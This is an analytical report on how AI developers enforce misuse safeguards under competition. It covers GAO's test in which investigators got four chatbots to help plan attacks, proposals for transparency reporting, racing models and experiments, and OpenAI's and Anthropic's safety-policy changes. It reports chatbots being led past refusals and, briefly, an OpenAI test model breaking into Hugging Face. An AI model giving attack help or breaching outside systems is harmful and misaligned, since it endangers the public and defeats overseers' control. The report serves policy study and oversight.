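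International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions flaws in the plans, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date on which the expected event wasn't taking place. The investigators also filled gaps with outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that GAO's report didn't always separate these from what ChatGPT had contributed. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful. GAO could have made one by giving a second team the same task and 12 hours with a search engine.

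GAO did not disclose which product gave which answers, to avoid helping anyone repeat the attacks. It also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the products, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO tested each product only once and did not give them all the same task.

Each product was tested only once, but the four results together are still informative. If every product had a 50% chance of giving way to a determined investigator, all four would have done so only about one time in 16, so the real chance was probably higher than 50% for most of them. Taken with the earlier results, this suggests that developers differ a lot in how they treat someone who asks openly, and that in spring 2026 none of these four products could reliably stop a patient person who knew the usual tricks.

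The developers say they have since strengthened their safeguards. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. This result is encouraging but probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI reused a fixed list of old requests, while the investigators could adapt theirs when a model refused.

GAO's tests also provide rare evidence of how companies handle dangerous accounts. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history, and the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault. Such a late suspension wouldn't have kept the plan from a real attacker, but a police referral at that point might still have stopped the attack, because the attacker would still have needed to buy the materials and travel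 to the target.

Testing whether a developer would make that referral is much harder. A successful test could send police to a researcher's home and delay their response to a real emergency. Researchers would need to warn the police in advance, or arrange for someone senior at the developer to intercept the report before it was sent. The second arrangement would make it easier for the company to prepare for the test.

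### What OpenAI's Community Safety Report would need to contain

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will explain how OpenAI detects and responds to violence and other dangers, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not listed which figures the report will include or committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of account bans.

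To allow comparison, the report would have to give the number of active users, how many accounts OpenAI flagged for violence, how many of these a person reviewed, how many it banned, and how many it referred to the police. Outsiders could then see how many cases ended at each stage. If OpenAI had banned 10,000 people for violence and referred 400, they could ask why it didn't refer the other 9,600. Without the number of bans, they can't tell whether 400 is nearly all of the dangerous users OpenAI found or a small fraction.

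The report should break down referrals by country and type of threat, and include at least a rough account of what the police found. For bans, it should include appeals and reversals, with those involving violence counted separately, because a total dominated by spam would hide mistakes about violent users. It should also include figures on banned users who return. OpenAI promised Canada it would get better at catching them.

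Missed cases are the hardest to measure. OpenAI could have people read a random sample of chats that its systems did not flag, but planned violence is so rare that the sample might contain no cases.

A more practical method is to start with violent cases that OpenAI learned about from someone else, such as the police, a victim or a journalist. OpenAI could then check whether it had already flagged each user's account. If it had flagged only 10 of 40, its systems would be missing most such users. The method is biased because it leaves out attacks that a referral prevented, but it requires no new technology, and publishing the totals would not show users how to avoid detection.

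The report should also include figures for 2025. OpenAI loosened its referral criteria before the period the first edition will cover, so a report on the second half of 2026 alone can't show how much difference the change made. Later editions would need to use the same definitions or, whenever OpenAI changes them, recalculate the old figures. An outside auditor with access to the underlying cases could check both.

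These figures would let readers compare OpenAI with its own past, but they would need the same figures from other developers to compare the companies. Anthropic already reports the number of bans and appeals for the same half-years, so it could start by splitting the bans by cause and adding its police referrals.

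## How competition weakens or strengthens safeguards

Developers publish too little about enforcement for outsiders to measure how competition affects it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies and found that almost none acknowledged racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety as a risk, although a panel of 272 experts had ranked it among the most severe. The sample excluded companies not listed on a stock exchange, which then included OpenAI and Anthropic.

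In theory, competition could weaken misuse safeguards in several ways. Strict rules may drive away customers, close monitoring may drive away people who value privacy, and reviewers cost money. A rival's launch may leave less time for testing. Much of the harm from misuse also falls on people who are not customers. Only one of these effects is well supported by evidence.

### Customers lost to refusals and bans

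Someone who means no harm can switch to a rival's chatbot within seconds of being refused. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations with 15 models to estimate how often a refusal makes people give up. Chatbots' answers vary randomly, so Kireyev could compare what users did after a model refused a request with what they did after the same model answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 comparisons with enough data, a refusal reduced the chance that a user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six comparisons, including the one for the newer GPT-4.1-mini, showed no clear effect.

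If 60 of every 100 users normally continue a conversation, a 17-percentage-point drop leaves 43. But a person who abandons a conversation may come back the next day, and Kireyev did not measure lost accounts. The study also covers only requests with some sign of risk, so the people who stopped may include some whom a developer should want to lose.

Competition may affect how a model refuses more than whether it does. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study, found that people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly when the chatbot complied in part. Anthropic uses a similar compromise for Fable 5, a powerful model it released in June 2026. When Fable 5's safeguards block a question about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, they can pass it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, so the user still gets a reply. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How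 Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

Businesses that build products on a model can also put pressure on its safeguards. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) tested eight leading models with commercial goals written into their instructions. Six failed badly in 17 to 41% of scenarios, for example by inventing safety information or dismissing serious health risks. Claude Opus 4.5 had no such failures. The result shows that a developer can train a model to withstand this pressure, although it came from a customer instead of a rival developer and the harms were not misuse.

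There appears to be no public evidence of customers moving to a rival because of bans. Anthropic's mistaken suspension of Belo's accounts shows that a wrongful ban can stop a company's work and give it a good reason to leave. No developer publishes how many customers leave over bans.

### Privacy and Anthropic's retention rule

The best-documented case of competition changing a safeguard is Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. Forrester reports that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, but Anthropic said it changed nothing for organisations without one. Customers who objected could use the latest version of Opus, on which Anthropic did not impose the rule, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. From August, they could also consider OpenAI's zero-retention offer. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement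 for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic gave way in September, less than three months after it introduced the rule.

Large customers had a lot of leverage. The New Republic reports that two clients account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, though it is not known whether either complained. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists data retention among the reasons for the slow growth in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, along with unpopular models and a strong new model from OpenAI. Nobody has published an estimate of how much revenue the rule itself cost.

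It is also unclear how much safety Anthropic gave up. Help Net Security points out that the company never argued that its detection methods required 30 days. Its software still scans the records, though its staff can no longer read a suspicious exchange. OpenAI may go further. Metz reports that it is testing a system that would hide customers' text from the company even while its computers process it. If that becomes normal, developers may be unable to investigate a business account without the customer's help.

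This episode concerned businesses and cyberattacks. There appears to be no comparable evidence that individuals have left a chatbot because its developer reports people to the police.

### Reviewers, release dates and outsiders

A company under pressure to cut costs might hire too few reviewers. There appears to be no public evidence that a frontier developer has cut its review staff to keep up with a rival, and the biggest developers could afford many more reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and $35 billion in revenue over the year to September 2026. Checking every ban Anthropic made in the first half of 2026 would take roughly 900 people. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost $90 million a year, or about a quarter of 1% of revenue. Finding and training that many people may be harder than paying them. A small developer with similar traffic but little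 revenue would have more trouble affording enough reviewers.

Anthropic's new arrangement for businesses shifts some of this work to customers, who must now have their own staff review alerts. Customers asked for this because many of them must follow rules about who may see legal or financial material, and their employees already have clearance.

The evidence on release dates is mostly about what might happen. Anthropic warned investors that new models may arrive too fast to safeguard, but this does not show that it cut a particular test short. Companies selling shares commonly publish long lists of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News. Mowshowitz's more revealing reading of the same filing is that Anthropic plans to use its AI to build better AI, says it will lose to rivals if it fails, and does not intend to slow down alone. A company with that plan has a strong reason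 to keep tests short. Reliable testing before release has also become more difficult, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Customers can leave a developer that treats them badly, but the victims of an attacker or stalker who used its product cannot, because they never chose the product. A lawsuit may eventually make the developer pay for some of the harm. Until then, it can save money by being careless while others suffer most of the consequences. This economic argument is sound, but it does not show that any particular developer has reasoned this way.

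### A game between two companies

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how these pressures can combine. Two companies each choose strict or lax enforcement. If both are strict, each earns 10. If only one is lax, it attracts customers who dislike refusals and monitoring, and earns 13 minus its expected cost of incidents, while the strict company earns 8. If both are lax, neither takes customers from the other, and each earns 10 minus that cost.

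The table gives one company's earnings.

| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 8 |
| Lax, with an incident cost of 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Lax, with an incident cost of 4 | 9 | 6 |

With a cost of 1, a company earns more by being lax whatever its rival does. It earns 12 instead of 10 if the rival is strict, and 9 instead of 8 if the rival is lax. Both companies therefore choose to be lax and earn 9, although each would have earned 10 if both had stayed strict. Neither can improve its position by becoming strict alone, because its earnings would drop from 9 to 8.

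With a cost of 4, each company does better by being strict, whatever its rival does, so neither needs an agreement or special concern for the public to behave well.

For costs between 2 and 3, each company does better by doing the opposite of its rival. At a cost of 2.5, a lax company earns 10.5 against a strict rival, more than the 10 it would earn by being strict. Against a lax rival it earns only 7.5, less than the 8 it would earn by being strict. The market can therefore settle with one strict developer and one lax one even if their managers care equally about safety, so a gap between two developers' records is weak evidence that their values differ.

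The game leaves out harm to the public. Suppose a lax company loses 1 from its own incidents and other people lose 5. Both companies would still be lax, although together they would gain nothing from it and the public would lose 10. If each company had to bear the full loss of 6 from its own incidents, both would be strict.

### What changes the cost of an incident

A company's expected loss from an incident is the chance that it will have to answer for the incident, multiplied by what it would then lose. If it would lose 10, a 10% chance gives an expected loss of 1, and a 40% chance gives 4.

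The Tumbler Ridge shootings probably raised both the harm OpenAI could expect from missing a dangerous user and the chance that the public would find out. The threats of legislation and the lawsuits showed how much one missed case might harm the company. No developer could safely assume that a missed warning would stay secret after a journalist had reviewed the user's chats and a judge in the stalking case had ordered OpenAI to hand over logs. Anthropic's sale of shares in November gave it another reason to be careful, because its share price can now fall on the day an incident becomes public.

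Lax safeguards would cost developers more if courts awarded large damages, and less if lawsuits were dismissed or settled with chat logs kept sealed. The cost of strict safeguards could also change. It could rise if, for instance, a user whom a developer wrongly reported to the police won a large sum, and fall if better technology let developers detect misuse while annoying fewer customers.

OpenAI's police referrals rose after the shootings, which partly fits this account. But the company had begun revising its criteria before the attack, so the more serious consequences of missing a case may only have sped up a change already under way.

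### An experiment with racing players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, put them in pairs and had each play a company racing to develop a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also brought a higher immediate payoff. Each player got 1 if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the players split it if they tied.

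Only players who won or tied a race risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. Unsafe moves raised this risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time would face a 30% risk.

The researchers predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, but found no difference. Players' general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured separately, also did not predict their choices. A group with a 10% maximum, added later, seems to have taken somewhat more risks than the other two groups, although one caption in the paper mistakenly reverses this comparison.

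The rival's last move mattered more. In a simple comparison, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In a fuller analysis, they were about 1.9 times as high for a player whose own last move was safe. So a player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival's safe move would have a roughly 65 to 70% chance after an unsafe one.

The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title implies. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant by the usual statistical test, and it was not significant in a version that ignored players' opening moves. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, perhaps because unsafe moves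 had put them ahead.

Even the rival's influence is uncertain. The researchers had also planned a different analysis in advance, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout. In that analysis, the odds of a player making an unsafe move were only about 1.3 times as high when the rival had made one, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players liked risk from the start.

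The experiment also cannot show how much competition adds to risk-taking, because it had no comparison group of players developing the technology without a rival. Nobody outside the game could be harmed either, whereas the worst effects of weak safeguards fall on outsiders.

### A model of three racing labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a race in which three labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The first lab to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

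In the main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held them all to the pace that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither is a finding. Gan then set the value of arriving early so that racing labs would behave as the scenario describes. The model adds an estimate of how much more slowly labs would move under a common rule, and an explanation of why. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

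Labs race for two reasons in this model. Each one counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, since the rest falls on its two rivals, and a head start also takes the prize from them. Gan expresses both through the reduction in accumulated danger that a lab would demand before accepting one more month of delay. Under a common rule this is 0.25% a month, which is simply the cost of waiting for the money. For a racing lab it is

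3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.

The first term is the loss from waiting multiplied by three, because the lab counts only a third of the danger. In the second term, 0.075 is how much a one-month lead improves the odds of winning, 2 is the number of rivals, and 0.5 is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A racing lab will therefore accept a month's delay only if it adds 33 times as much safety as the labs would require if they decided together.

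It is harder to say which force matters more, because the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is still present. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule if labs still ignore some of the danger they create, but only 39% if each lab already counts all of it. Both forces are needed to produce such a fast race.

If one careful lab slows to the common pace, its rivals cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing power and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is only about a quarter of the reduction in risk that the common rule achieves.

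The model depends on the strong assumptions that labs choose one level of research and never change it, spend a fixed 5% of computing power on safety, and earn nothing from customers along the way. The catastrophe in the model is an AI system escaping human control, so the model does not cover misuse.

### From development speed to account enforcement

These studies are most relevant to testing before release. A developer that delays a launch to finish a test for biological misuse gives rivals a head start, as in both the experiment and the model.

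Race models are much less useful for predicting whether a developer will close an account or call the police. Those decisions are not part of a race to finish first, and reporting a dangerous user does not delay the next AI model. The main risk of strict enforcement is losing customers, and Gan's model does not include customer revenue.

The players in the experiment could also see their rival's last move. Developers can see each other's release dates and data policies but not referral thresholds, so OpenAI's managers could hardly have copied a rival's threshold in June 2025. Copying is more plausible for visible policies, and the dispute over data retention is consistent with this.

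A company that bears only part of the harm it could prevent tends to prevent too little of it, whether the harm comes from a new model or an old account. The size of this effect varies by case, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of a reliable product can change the outcome.

### When safety attracts customers

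Safety can also help a developer win business. When Anthropic announced its retention rule, it published statements of praise from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data software company, and Stripe, which processes payments. Anthropic chose which statements to publish, and other customers were unhappy enough to make it change course. Still, some buyers evidently wanted closer monitoring. If a criminal uses a stolen password to get into a company's AI account, the company may want the developer to notice.

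*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents an economic model in which competition can raise spending on safety. Several firms buy access to one developer's AI and compete for the same consumers. Two travel agencies, for example, might both use a chatbot to answer customers. If one agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice, that agency's costs rise and its rival takes some of its sales. Each agency therefore has an extra reason to make its chatbot safer, and together they spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit.

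The developer has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. Safety training makes its model more valuable to the agencies, but the developer receives only part of that value because it has to bargain with them over fees. It may therefore invest too little. Business customers can help by demanding safety that the developer would not have provided on its own.

Two assumptions limit what the model shows about misuse. First, Tsoy assumes that the harm falls on the firm that uses the AI, as it does when a chatbot embarrasses the firm. This excludes cases such as a person using a personal account to stalk someone, which does not harm a firm such as a travel agency. Second, Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful, which leaves out wrongful refusals and bans. Excluding customers who dislike strict rules makes competition look much better for safety.

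A developer may also fear a disaster that damages the whole industry. One of the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicted that developers would want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 accident that turned many Americans against nuclear power. The fear is reasonable, but a developer that prevents such a disaster also benefits rivals that did nothing to prevent it.

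Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubts that Anthropic's reputation for safety ever matched its conduct. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she describes a "veneer of safety" that the company used to market itself, and argues that it has focused on future catastrophes and neglected harm from today's chatbots. In tests with supposed school shooters, Claude refused far more often than most of its rivals, which suggests that she overstates her case. But she too assumes that safety helps sell the product.

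### Promises after February 2026

If a visible tragedy makes companies try to outdo each other's safety commitments, OpenAI's rivals should have matched or exceeded the promises it made after Tumbler Ridge. The table compares the main announcements with what the other company did.

| Announcement in 2026 | What came before it | The other company's position |
|---|---|---|
| February: OpenAI tells Canada that it has loosened its referral criteria and promises police contacts | The shootings and a summons to Ottawa | Anthropic's rules allow it to report users but do not require it |
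| April: OpenAI commits to notifying police of imminent and credible risks | Its chief executive's apology to the town | The same |
| June: Anthropic requires 30 days of records from its most powerful models | Concern about new kinds of cyberattack | OpenAI offers zero retention in August |
| September: Anthropic lets businesses hold the records themselves | Customers' objections and OpenAI's offer | OpenAI tests a system that would hide customers' text from its own staff |
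| October: OpenAI publishes a referral total and promises regular reports | British Columbia's lawsuit in September | Anthropic publishes bans and appeals, but no referral total in its Transparency Hub |

OpenAI promised more twice after the tragedy, each time in response to pressure on the company itself from ministers, grieving families or courts. Anthropic was also reporting some users to the police, but it did not match OpenAI's commitment to do so. The public record therefore supports the claim that a tragedy can lead the company involved to promise more, but it does not show developers competing to make stronger commitments on police referrals.

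The clearest case of one developer responding to another is the dispute over data retention, in which OpenAI and Anthropic both moved towards giving customers more privacy. This need not weaken protection against misuse if OpenAI's system works as well as Anthropic's original rule, but neither company has published the results that would show whether it does.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI may have changed their internal rules after February without announcing it. A company that has not had a tragedy may prefer to stay quiet, since a new promise about violent users invites questions about how it handled such users in the past.

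### Enforcement that customers cannot see

A developer can win over customers and ministers as soon as it publishes a promise to prevent misuse. It gets little credit for better enforcement, because outsiders don't see the attacks that its reviewers prevent.

Suppose two companies publish the same promise to report dangerous users, and each has 100 such users. The first company finds 80 of them and the second finds 40. If one in 20 missed cases becomes a public scandal, the first company can expect one scandal and the second can expect three. At $10 million per scandal, the second company would save $20 million by matching the first. If the extra reviewers cost $30 million, the second company has no financial reason to hire them, even though they would find 40 more dangerous users.

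If journalists and courts instead uncover one missed case in ten, the better company can expect two scandals and the worse one six. Matching its rival would then save the worse company $40 million, enough to cover the cost of the reviewers. The promise is the same in both examples, but the company's decision changes with the chance that outsiders will discover a failure.

Some safeguard failures would be almost impossible for customers to notice, because the developer's usage policy would stay the same. Anthropic, for example, warned investors that its classifiers and monitoring systems could become outdated or be disabled by accident, NDTV Profit reports.

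The sharp rise in OpenAI's referrals shows that it changed its practice as well as its wording. But customers comparing chatbots can't check how often OpenAI misses someone it should report, even though they can read its commitment to call the police.

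## Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival does

A company's documents usually don't show commercial pressure on its safeguards. One exception is an adjustment clause, a line in a safety framework that lets a developer change its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without those safeguards. OpenAI has had one since April 2025. Anthropic instead addressed the same problem in February 2026 by dropping a commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind.

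### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological agent. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by helping an expert develop a novel agent as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model before releasing it, and the risk from a Critical model during development.

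If another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, the clause lets OpenAI "adjust" the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, subject to four conditions. In practice this means lowering them, since a company needs no special permission to be stricter.

| Condition | What OpenAI would have to do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
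| Confirm that the risk has changed | Establish that the rival's model is at least High and lacks comparable safeguards | How a released model answers, but not how the rival monitors its users |
| Judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise | Estimate how much extra harm its own weaker safeguards would allow | OpenAI's reasoning, if it publishes enough of it |
| Acknowledge the adjustment publicly | Issue a statement | Whether the statement exists |
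| Stay more protective than the rival | Compare both companies' safeguards and share information to support the claim | Depends on what OpenAI shares |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, mentions only models that a rival releases, but the framework itself also covers models that a rival develops without releasing. An unreleased model gives criminals no new tool, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that weakening the safeguards on its public product in response added no risk.

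OpenAI judges all four conditions itself, and no outside body has to agree. A group of its safety leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The first condition may be the hardest to meet. OpenAI could buy access to a rival's chatbot and see what it refuses, but it can't see how many reviewers the rival employs or which accounts it closes. In late 2026 OpenAI said it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company in that position can't "rigorously confirm" that a rival's safeguards are weaker, or that its own are still stronger. Confirmation would be easiest for a model that anyone can download and run at home, because its developer can't monitor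 those users at all.

### Whether OpenAI has kept the clause or used it

The clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI's compliance document from May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, contains no equivalent, but OpenAI said in it that the company would also keep using the Preparedness Framework.

The newer framework may make the clause harder to use. In it, OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and makes no exception for what rivals do. It also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI could therefore meet all four conditions of the clause and still have to hold a model back, though it decides what counts as acceptable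 under the newer framework too.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and another, Astra, seemed to be nearing the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds to rate Astra as Critical, the company's first model at that level. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described an unfinished framework for documenting the safety of training runs. No replacement for the April 2025 text of the Preparedness Framework seems to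 have appeared.

There is also no sign that OpenAI has ever used the clause. Its own rules would have required it to say so publicly, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it hasn't, if it follows those rules.

OpenAI's most visible decisions since then have instead added safeguards. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one stage of training for models intended for release, and a hold on the largest planned run of that kind. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards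 but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

However, OpenAI can take rivals into account without using the clause. When its safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it weighs, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of how rivals protect their models. The four conditions do not apply to this step. The group could decide that modest safeguards are enough because a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help, and OpenAI would not have to call that an adjustment. The company promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may summarise or redact it.

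Outsiders would find such a change hard to spot, because they can't tell whether safeguards have weakened without knowing how strong they were before. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique on an online forum, calls the High standard "super vague", because a promise to sufficiently minimise risk doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

### The argument from marginal risk

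OpenAI's clause is based on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists. Suppose a rival's free model explains to anyone how to grow a dangerous virus. Refusing the same request in ChatGPT would then stop few attackers, because they could use the rival's model, but it would still hinder students and vaccine researchers nearly as much as before.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* predicts that the most advanced cyber capabilities will not stay limited to a few leading American labs for long. If that is right, a developer will be able to point to a growing number of other models when it argues that its own safeguards no longer matter much.

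The framework's fixed baseline is a useful limit on this reasoning. OpenAI judges whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon by comparing it with the tools that existed in 2021, so a rival's unsafe model from 2026 doesn't make OpenAI's own model look less dangerous. OpenAI would still have to rate its model High, and could change only the safeguards that follow from the rating. OpenAI also tracks only dangers that are "net new" compared with tools such as those of 2021, and credits Meta's safety framework as one influence on its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

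Suppose 100 people a year want an AI model's help with a biological weapon, and 60 of them find and use a capable model that Company A offers without safeguards. Company B has an equally capable model with good safeguards and is considering dropping them. The argument holds if B's model would attract only the same 60 people, because dropping the safeguards would then add no new misusers.

But the two models probably reach different people. A's model might need an expensive computer and some technical skill, while B's is an app on half the phones in the country. Suppose B's model, without safeguards, would help 50 of the original 60 people and 20 others. The total would rise by a third, from 60 to 80, even though an equally dangerous model was already free.

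The argument also gets weaker when several companies use it in turn. Suppose each accepts an increase of up to 10% over whatever level it finds, because it considers 10% not meaningful. Company B raises the number of people who get help from 60 to 66, and Companies C, D and E raise it to about 73, 80 and 88. Each of the four can truthfully report a small increase, even though together they have raised the total by 46%.

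A developer could avoid this by measuring any increase in risk from the level before the first unsafe release, or by counting all developers' adjustments together. OpenAI doesn't define a meaningful increase or specify which starting point it would use.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival helps, but less than it seems to. A company bound by such a clause can't be the first to lower its safeguards or become the least protective, but it can keep lowering them as the least protective rival does. If that rival blocks 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 95% to 55% and still satisfy this condition. If the rival then drops to 20%, OpenAI could drop to 25%.

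A developer can also block a larger share of dangerous requests than its rival and still allow much more harm. Say a small rival receives ten dangerous requests and blocks half of them, so five succeed. OpenAI, with a hundred times as many users, receives 1,000 and blocks 60%, so 400 succeed, 80 times as many. For a company of OpenAI's size, the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise matters far more than the comparison with the rival.

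How long the rival's model stays dangerous also matters. People will keep copies of a downloadable model for good, but a company that runs its model as an online service can fix it within days. OpenAI doesn't promise to restore its own safeguards if the rival fixes its model.

### Is the clause a race to the bottom?

Critics objected as soon as OpenAI published the clause. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quote Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure really governs the company's decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more broadly about the new framework, fearing that companies might give less priority to particular risks just as their models come close to posing them.

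OpenAI anticipated Tegmark's objection, since it says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. The forum critique contains a better defence of the clause, which is that a company that lowers its safeguards and admits it is preferable to one that does so quietly, and that the clause may make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. The critique also expresses doubt that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival.

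Tegmark is right that the clause makes another company's carelessness an accepted reason for lowering safeguards. Whether this makes things worse depends on what OpenAI would do without the clause. A firm promise to keep the safeguards whatever rivals did would be safer. But the framework is voluntary, and a developer under enough pressure can rewrite it. A clause that requires OpenAI to tell the public is better than a quiet rewrite. The clause's weakest part is that OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions.

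### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic openly rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each would need to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up.

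Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, crossing a threshold previously meant stopping unless the company could be certain of safety, whereas the new version allows more flexible responses.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a different stated aim, which is to ensure that, from the point of view of the whole world, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". A model can pass that test with a higher risk of catastrophe if its benefits are large enough. A developer can also argue that its model's marginal risk is small if rivals are about to release something similar.

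*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company had also hoped that the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but it had not. One executive told TIME, in an interview quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

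Anthropic still takes on some duties by itself. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. It puts industry-wide recommendations in a separate section and commitments related to competitors in an appendix. The reports can show whether Anthropic is falling behind its own plans. That is useful, but a reader who learns from a report that a model is dangerous is in a weaker position than one who could point to a rule requiring the company to stop. Anthropic also changes the rules often, and had issued four more versions by 8 July.

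### Does a lone pause do any good?

OpenAI's clause rests on the assumption that a careful company's safeguards achieve little once a rival has released an unsafe model. Anthropic goes further and claims that a careful company can do harm by stopping, because that leaves the lead to others.

This could be true, but it is hard to test. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a lab that slowed down alone still made the world safer, though much less than a common rule did. The model leaves out a leading company's possible influence on laws and on its rivals' habits, which could be the main thing the company loses by pausing.

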